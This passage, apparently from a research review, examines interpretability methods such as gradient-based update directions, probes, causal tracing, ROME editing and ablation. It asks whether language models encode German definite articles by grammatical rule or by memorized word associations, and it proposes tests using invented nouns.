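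With the original letters, an intervention towards one answer raised the model's preference for that answer by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B meant "taboo" and C meant "normal", the preference for the old letter still rose by 3.00, while the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. Under all five rearrangements, the intervention affected the preference for the letter more than the preference for the meaning.

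Gao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, so directions don't always follow the letter. But a researcher who had tested only the original letters could not have known whether a direction followed the letter or the meaning. Similarly, every training example for a German transition uses the same two words, so an update that raises "die" could represent either the word itself or the grammatical feature.

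### Choosing a layer

A direction can cover one layer of the network or all of them. For the sparse autoencoders and the three contrastive means, Drechsel and Herbold tried each layer separately and all layers together, and kept the option with the best detection on validation data. They chose a single layer in 93.1 per cent of decisions. On test data, the best single layer also gave better detection than all layers together in 83.7 per cent of comparisons.

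Intervention gained much less from a single layer. It was stronger there in 52.6 per cent of comparisons, which is close to a coin toss. The averages differ between methods:

| Method | Single layer chosen | Change in detection | Change in intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.1% | +0.053 | −0.020 |
| Activation values, mean | 88.0% | +0.095 | −0.028 |
| Activation gradients, mean | 97.5% | +0.207 | +0.072 |
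| Parameter gradients, mean | 91.4% | +0.143 | +0.013 |

Each change is the score for the best single layer minus the score for all layers. Intervening with the activation-gradient mean worked better on a single layer than on all layers, while intervening with the activation-value mean worked worse.

Activation gradients worked twice as well as activation values for intervention, but this was partly due to how the researchers chose the layer. They intervened at the layer that was best for detection, which suited activation gradients and weakened the effect of activation values. When they repeated the comparison using all layers for every method, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activation values. Parameter gradients still worked best for intervention, and activation values for detection. Choosing each method's layer by its intervention score on validation data would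 be a fairer test of how much activation gradients add.

GRADIEND and the other encoder-decoder methods always used all layers. The German directions also cover all the selected weights, so nobody has measured whether a single layer would work better for articles.

Drechsel and Herbold examined individual layers for every task in only two models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. In these models, the layers where detection was strong were not necessarily those where intervention was strong. A probe that detects German case most easily in the sixth layer, for example, would therefore be a poor guide to which weights to update.

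### What carries over to German

None of the 15 tasks tests German gender or case. One task includes German text, but it only involves identifying whether a passage is in English, French or German. The trained probe was run on pronoun number in five models, but not on grammatical person.

English pronouns such as "I" also lack the syncretism of German articles, so a method could score high on the pronoun tasks without being able to separate the different uses of "der".

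All ten models predict from left to right, while the clearest German encoder results come from masked models. In a masked model, the noun after the blank can influence the activations at the blank, so interventions based on activation values might work better than they did on English pronouns. Comparing a probe, an activation-gradient mean and GRADIEND on the same German sentences would need no new data, because the twelve datasets already exist.

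## What the results show about where grammar is stored

Drechsel and colleagues designed the German study to decide between two hypotheses. Under the memorization hypothesis, language models "memorize surface-level grammatical associations without utilizing the underlying rules". Under the rule-encoding hypothesis, they generate text from "internally represented abstract grammatical rules". The argument from the experiments has four steps:

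1. If a model chooses articles by rule, an update learned for one cell should affect only that cell, or spread to cells related to it by gender or case.
2. The updates also changed article probabilities in unrelated cells that use the same word, and directions for the same two articles shared many of their largest entries.
3. So the models do not encode articles in a strictly rule-based way.
4. So they rely at least partly on memorized associations.

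The two hypotheses don't cover every possibility. Under the memorization hypothesis as worded, models don't use the rules at all. Drechsel and colleagues describe their results as a mixture of structured generalization and word-specific effects, which counts against both hypotheses.

Their conclusion also varies in strength. In the discussion, they write that memorization holds "at least to some extent". In the limitations section, they infer that models also memorize more complex grammatical systems, since models don't learn even this small, regular one through rules. It seems at least as likely that models do use rules for more complex systems. A model can memorize how six very common words behave in frequent contexts using little capacity. German adjective endings apply to thousands of adjectives, many of them rare, so a rule would spare the model much more memorization there.

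### Can a model follow the rules and still spill over?

The calculation with twelve cell vectors has already shown that a model with perfect grammar can spill over. One reason is that GRADIEND's training data only ask for "die" in place of "der" in certain sentences, without specifying how the model should get there. Suppose a model looks up the noun's gender, works out the case and then picks the article from a table. Several different changes would make "die" more likely in "Der Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean), and some of them would also affect "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water):

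| What the update changes | "der Löffel" | "der Katze" |
|---|---|---|
| The stored gender of "Löffel" | Towards "die" | No effect |
| The article listed for the masculine nominative | Towards "die" | No effect |
| The estimate of gender and case, shifted towards feminine nominative in every sentence | Towards "die" | Towards "die" |
| The general balance between the words "der" and "die" | Towards "die" | Towards "die" |

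A gradient step makes all of these changes at once, each in proportion to how strongly it affects the choice between the two words, so the first step of the argument is too strong.

Drechsel and colleagues could answer that the amount of spillover still matters. EuroBERT's update barely affected the feminine dative, so an update can be fairly local, and large spillover in another model might mean that model lacks separate weights for gender and case. This is reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how much spillover a rule-following model would show.

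Researchers could get such an estimate by training a small network on artificial German, leaving some combinations of noun and case out of the training text, and checking whether the network still chose the right articles for them. If it did, memorization could not explain those choices, and applying GRADIEND to the network would show how much spillover to expect from a model that follows the rules.

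Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can only reveal mechanisms that a single update direction can express, so they may miss rules that are spread across the network or depend heavily on context. The lack of a clean rule pattern could therefore come from the method.

### Two readings of shared weights

Drechsel and colleagues interpret shared weights as evidence against separate grammatical mechanisms. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, interpret shared units as evidence for an abstract grammatical category.

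The researchers studied seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using pairs of English sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. They used 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 per cent of units (individual entries in the model's internal vectors) whose activations differed most clearly between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

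Three of the categories concern agreement: between determiner and noun ("these books"), between subject and verb ("the books are") and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to. On average, each type shared 15 to 23 per cent of its units with the other types, but only 6 to 8 per cent with phenomena unrelated to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. They found a similar pattern in Russian and Chinese.

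The two interpretations are compatible because an overlap is evidence only about what the two tasks have in common. The English tasks involve the same kind of grammar but different words. The overlap between the German directions for "der" and "die" is more likely to come from the words, since those are the same and the grammar differs.

One weakness of the English evidence is that some of the overlap between types of agreement may reflect a general response to changed words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, nearly as much as the least similar types of agreement overlapped with each other.

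### Rules also need memory

The third step, that the encoding isn't strictly rule-based, depends on what "strictly" means. One exact definition is that the probability of an article a in a sentence x depends only on the gender g and the case c:

P(a | x) = P(a | g, c)

Under this definition, the particular noun and the rest of the sentence make no further difference. Hardly any trained network would meet this standard. GermanBERT's probability for "die" already varied between masculine nominative sentences before any update, so the model does not satisfy the equation. The third step is therefore probably true, but establishing it does not require an update direction.

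A model could also follow the rule while being unsure about gender and case. The probability of an article would then be the total probability of all the cells that use it:

P(a | x) = sum of P(g, c | x) over the cells whose article is a

Suppose that for "Ich gebe ___ Katze Wasser" a model assigns 94 per cent probability to the feminine dative, 4 per cent to the feminine accusative and 2 per cent to the feminine nominative, so it gives "der" 94 per cent and "die" 6 per cent. If an update moves 5 points from the dative to the nominative, "die" rises to 11 per cent. This rise would count as spillover in the German study, although the rule that links gender and case to articles hasn't changed and the model has used no memorized pairing of words.

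#### Storing the gender of nouns

The more arbitrary noun gender is, the more of it a model has to memorize, even if the model follows rules. "Der Nabel" (the navel), "die Gabel" (the fork) and "das Kabel" (the cable) have three genders, though the nouns differ only in their first letter. *INCLUSIFY* (2022), which covers gender-inclusive German, describes noun gender as "almost completely arbitrary" and says that learners have to memorize a lot by rote.

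Other linguists consider German gender more regular. *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (2024) cites Hellinger and Bußmann's estimate that sound and form predict the gender of about 90 per cent of one-syllable German nouns. A model would still have to store the exceptions. It could then use a rule to choose the article from the stored gender, so evidence that it has memorized something about "Gabel" doesn't show that it has memorized "die Gabel".

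Drechsel and colleagues could fairly limit their hypotheses to what happens after the model has identified the noun's gender, but their updates don't isolate that step. The gradients come from whole sentences and can change how the model recognizes a noun's gender as well as how it uses that gender.

#### From "not a strict rule" to "memorized"

The fourth step requires positive evidence for memorization, and spillover may not provide it. If a model stored "der Löffel" and "der Katze" as separate pairings, changing one would not necessarily affect the other, but spillover requires the two sentences to share something inside the model. Memorization could still explain spillover if the stored associations were broader, for example between "der" and the kinds of sentences in which it usually appears, but Drechsel and colleagues don't specify which associations they mean.

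The encoded values, the probability changes and the weight overlaps all suggest that grammar is tied to the surface word. But these results aren't independent, because all three analyses start from gradients for the same pairs of words.

The suggestion that larger models memorize less is also uncertain. Drechsel and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models memorize more of their training text word for word. This finding doesn't refute the suggestion, because reciting a passage differs from choosing a grammatical article, but it doesn't support it either.

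### Editing a fact without finding where it is stored

Even an update that changed only grammatical gender would not establish where the model stores gender. The most detailed evidence on this question comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layers that seem to hold a fact are also the best ones to edit.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing:

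1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the original probability returns.

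If the probability largely recovers, the restored activations carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues then used the editing method ROME to replace the right answer with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

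The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the score at a layer and the tracing result for that layer was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if edits work best where the model stores a fact.

The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and the tracing result explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so the tracing result added almost nothing to what the choice of layer already explained.

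Scores so close to 100 per cent may leave little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tried versions of the task designed to resemble causal tracing more closely. Even in the most favourable version, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

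They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The experiments used short English prompts about facts, so grammar could behave differently. But an update direction for "der" and "die" could override grammatical information in the same way.

#### Random locations can work as well

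The random locations that Wang and Veitch edited were attention heads, small components that move information between words. Their experiment on truthfulness used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

Adding a direction derived from the selected heads' activations made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure often had no noticeable effect on 16 random heads. The selected heads' advantage largely disappeared once Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set.

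Of the 24 heads tested one at a time, five were each enough to produce the full effect, and none of those five had an accurate probe. If five separate locations each work, a successful edit at one of them can't show that the behaviour is stored there.

Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of "localized". A behaviour is localized in the weak sense if an edit at a given location can change it, which any successful edit demonstrates. The strong sense requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. The German updates provide evidence of localization in the weak sense.

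Their experiment also shows how a test of the top thousand German weights could go wrong. A researcher might compare the effect of applying only those entries of a GRADIEND direction with the effect of applying a thousand random entries from the same direction. The top entries would almost certainly have more effect, simply because they are larger. A fair comparison would train a separate update for each random set of weights.

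*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), which examines ROME and two related editing methods, also cautions that the edited layers need not be where a model retrieves facts. It doesn't extend this caution to grammar, and it leaves the grammatical side effects of editing to future research.

### Weights that store, transmit or only make a change easy

A weight can matter to the choice of article because it stores information, such as the gender of "Löffel", or because it transmits information that other weights store. Even a weight with no role in the current choice may matter, if adjusting it is an easy way to change that choice.

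An invented model with four weights shows why an update direction can confuse these roles. Let the gap between the logits of "die" and "der" be

gap = t × s(noun) + 5u

The weight s(noun) stores a noun's gender, with s(Löffel) = −2 for masculine and s(Gabel) = 2 for feminine. The weight t, which equals 1, passes this information on. The weight u multiplies a constant input of 5 but equals 0, so it contributes nothing. The gap is −2 for "Löffel" and 2 for "Gabel", and the model correctly chooses "der Löffel" and "die Gabel".

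The table gives the gap after setting each weight to zero. The last column contains the weight's entry in the ideal decoder vector v, the signed average of the gradient differences for the two nouns:

| Weight | Role | Gap for "Löffel" without it | Gap for "Gabel" without it | Entry in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(Löffel) | Stores a gender | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| s(Gabel) | Stores a gender | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
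| t | Transmits gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | Unused | −2 | 2 | 5 |

The unused weight has by far the largest entry in v. The weight that transmits gender has an entry of zero, because raising it favours "der" for "Löffel" and "die" for "Gabel", and these effects cancel in the average. Adding 0.1 times v to the weights changes the gap for "Löffel" from −2 to 0.55, so the model now scores "die" above "der". Nearly all of this change comes from the previously unused weight.

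In real networks, large inputs that have little to do with grammar are a concern. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a control with arbitrary labels partly to check that they hadn't merely selected units with unusually large activations.

#### Removing the top weights

Ablation, which sets weights to zero, tests whether the model needs those weights. In the invented model, it correctly separates the roles of u, s(Löffel) and t. Removing u changes nothing, removing s(Löffel) affects one noun, and removing t affects both nouns. But ablation can mislead when a network stores the same information twice, because removing either copy may have no visible effect.

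Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated units instead of weights. They used half of the sentence pairs to select the top 1 per cent of units, set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. The model's accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points after removing a random 1 per cent.

The effect varied greatly between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral to 0.8 in DeepSeek. Phenomena with more consistent units did not show larger effects. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a grammatical error without the model depending on that unit.

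Drechsel and colleagues did not remove the top thousand weights of their directions. Removing them and measuring article choice in all twelve cells would test whether GermanBERT needs these weights. The control should remove other weights of similar size from the same matrices, because removing large weights may damage a model even if those weights do not affect article choice.

### Neurons for singular and plural

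In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradients to look for individual neurons responsible for grammatical number, which is closer to the German question. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT had to choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those".

They gave each neuron a score based on how the probability P of the right word changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value w:

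score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

Here P′ is the slope of the probability and γ runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula changes one neuron at a time, the integral simplifies to P(w) − P(0), the probability the right word loses when the neuron is set to zero. Setting high-scoring neurons to zero in a later test is therefore bound to lower the right word's probability in the sentences used for the search. The informative results are the effects on other words and whether the model's final choice changes.

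The search found one neuron for the plural and another for the singular. The plural neuron appeared for every tested combination of a noun with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that".

Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that had not been part of the search, including "two", "both" and "several". But it lowered the probability of "scattered" as well, which has no grammatical number ("scattered rioting" is correct) but appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the neurons capture which words tend to appear together.

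I find this less decisive than they do. If the neuron represented the general idea of "several things", we would expect the effect on "two" and "several". Such a neuron could also produce the effect on "scattered", which often describes more than one thing.

Niu and colleagues' results on BERT's final choice of determiner are clearer. BERT preferred the right determiner in all of the sentence pairs before the intervention and in 94.8 per cent afterwards, the largest drop in the four determiner tests they list. The neurons influence the choice, but the rest of the network is usually enough to make it correctly. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use rather than grammatical knowledge.

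#### When a narrow effect also looks like memorization

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to change "are" to "is" in "The authors near the taxi drivers are". The edited model used "is" with "authors" in other sentences, but it still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are". The researchers take the lack of change for "pilots" as evidence that the edit changed an association between particular words.

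In the German study, the evidence for memorization is that updates affected too many sentences, while here it is that an edit affected too few. Both arguments make sense. A rule for subject-verb agreement should apply to both authors and pilots, and a rule for the masculine nominative shouldn't apply to the feminine dative. But how many sentences an edit affects also depends on how it was made. Researchers typically judge factual edits partly by whether they leave similar prompts unchanged, so editing methods are designed to have narrow effects. GRADIEND averages over thousands of sentences, which favours broad effects. Neither result can therefore settle how the unedited model stores grammar.

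### Testing models on invented nouns

A more direct way to distinguish rules from memorized combinations is to test the model on a made-up noun, which it can't have memorized. Linguists call this a wug test, after a study in which Jean Berko had children complete a sentence about one "wug" and then two.

Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, created a test of German plurals using made-up nouns. They generated 200 nouns of four to seven letters and removed those whose plural was already a German word, leaving 174. Twenty-one volunteers filled in the plural in "Hier ist ein/e ... Jetzt sind es zwei ..." (here is a ..., now there are two ...). Plurals suit a test of generalization because German has eight ways to form them, and the most common ending, "-en", may not be the one speakers use by default for new words. Drechsel and colleagues cite the study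 as evidence that even strong models generalize unevenly to new words, but the study doesn't test how a model chooses "der", "die" or "das".

Results in other languages differ on what makes generalization difficult. Drechsel and colleagues also cite Anh and colleagues (2024), who found that the complexity of a language's word forms predicts how well models handle invented words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that the number of speakers is a better predictor. The test used 30 invented words, balanced for gender, and covered Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish.

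A language with more speakers probably supplies more training text, so the second result suggests that models need many examples, which would be true whether they learned rules or memorized patterns. The test words were also real words with the first consonant changed, so a model could sometimes succeed by copying the ending of the original word.

*Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) avoids familiar word pairs in another way, by having people and a GPT model choose a Spanish article for an English noun. For nouns that don't refer to people, the model's choice matched the gender of the Spanish translation in 96 per cent of cases when the translation was masculine and in 80 per cent when it was feminine. People's choices matched in 89 and 62 per cent of cases, respectively.

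The model did better, at 88 per cent, on feminine nouns whose Spanish form reveals the gender, such as "border" ("frontera"). Spanish articles rarely appear next to English nouns in ordinary text, so memorized pairs can't easily explain these choices. The model seems to have applied the gender of a Spanish word that wasn't in the sentence. This is evidence for a reusable representation of gender, though a preference for masculine articles could account for part of the 96 per cent.

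#### A version for German articles

For German, the test could introduce an invented noun with "ein" or "eine" (a) and then ask for the definite article in a different role. The noun "Pabel" could be introduced either way:

| Introduction | Subject: "___ Pabel schläft" | Recipient: "Ich gebe ___ Pabel Wasser" |
|---|---|---|
| "Das ist eine Pabel" | die | der |
| "Das ist ein Pabel" | der or das | dem |

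The noun is the same throughout, so its form can't be used to choose the right article. Always pairing "eine" with "die" would fail when the noun becomes a recipient. The test also includes syncretism, where one form has more than one grammatical function, because "der" appears in both rows.

A researcher could run this test on left-to-right models without the extra classifier by comparing the probability of the complete sentence with "der Pabel" to that of the same sentence with "dem Pabel". Averaging over many invented nouns would reduce the effect of any one noun resembling a real word.

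*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) concerns early word learning, not German, but its design would be useful for a German test. Its 1,040 test items include nouns from the training data, new nouns and new sentence frames. Some items contain both the noun and a familiar frame, while others contain only the noun. A German version could make the same distinctions to test whether a model relies on the noun, the sentence pattern or both.

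#### Held-out nouns and frequency

Researchers could train GRADIEND on sentences with one set of nouns and test the update on held-out nouns. Success would show that the direction isn't specific to the training nouns, but the language model's own training data would have included the held-out nouns too. To test whether the language model had memorized article-noun combinations, researchers would have to train one on text without any sentences containing selected combinations, such as "der Gabel". If the model still produced "der Gabel" after learning "die Gabel", it must have generalized.

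Word frequency offers an easier test that uses existing models. Within one cell, a researcher could compare the model's preference for the right article with two counts from its training text: how often the noun appears overall, and how often it appears with that article. Even a model that follows rules needs enough examples to learn a noun's gender, so the first count should help predict the preference. Rarity alone may likewise explain the failures that Mewes and colleagues found with new pronouns. If the second count still helped predict the preference among equally common nouns, that would be evidence that the model had memorized which articles and nouns appear together.

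Invented nouns could also test how to interpret spillover. After applying the masculine–feminine update for the nominative, a researcher could compare "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" with the same sentence using an invented feminine noun. The logit gap should move less for the invented noun if spillover depends on memorized pairings with "Katze", but by about the same amount for both nouns if the update simply favours the word "die".
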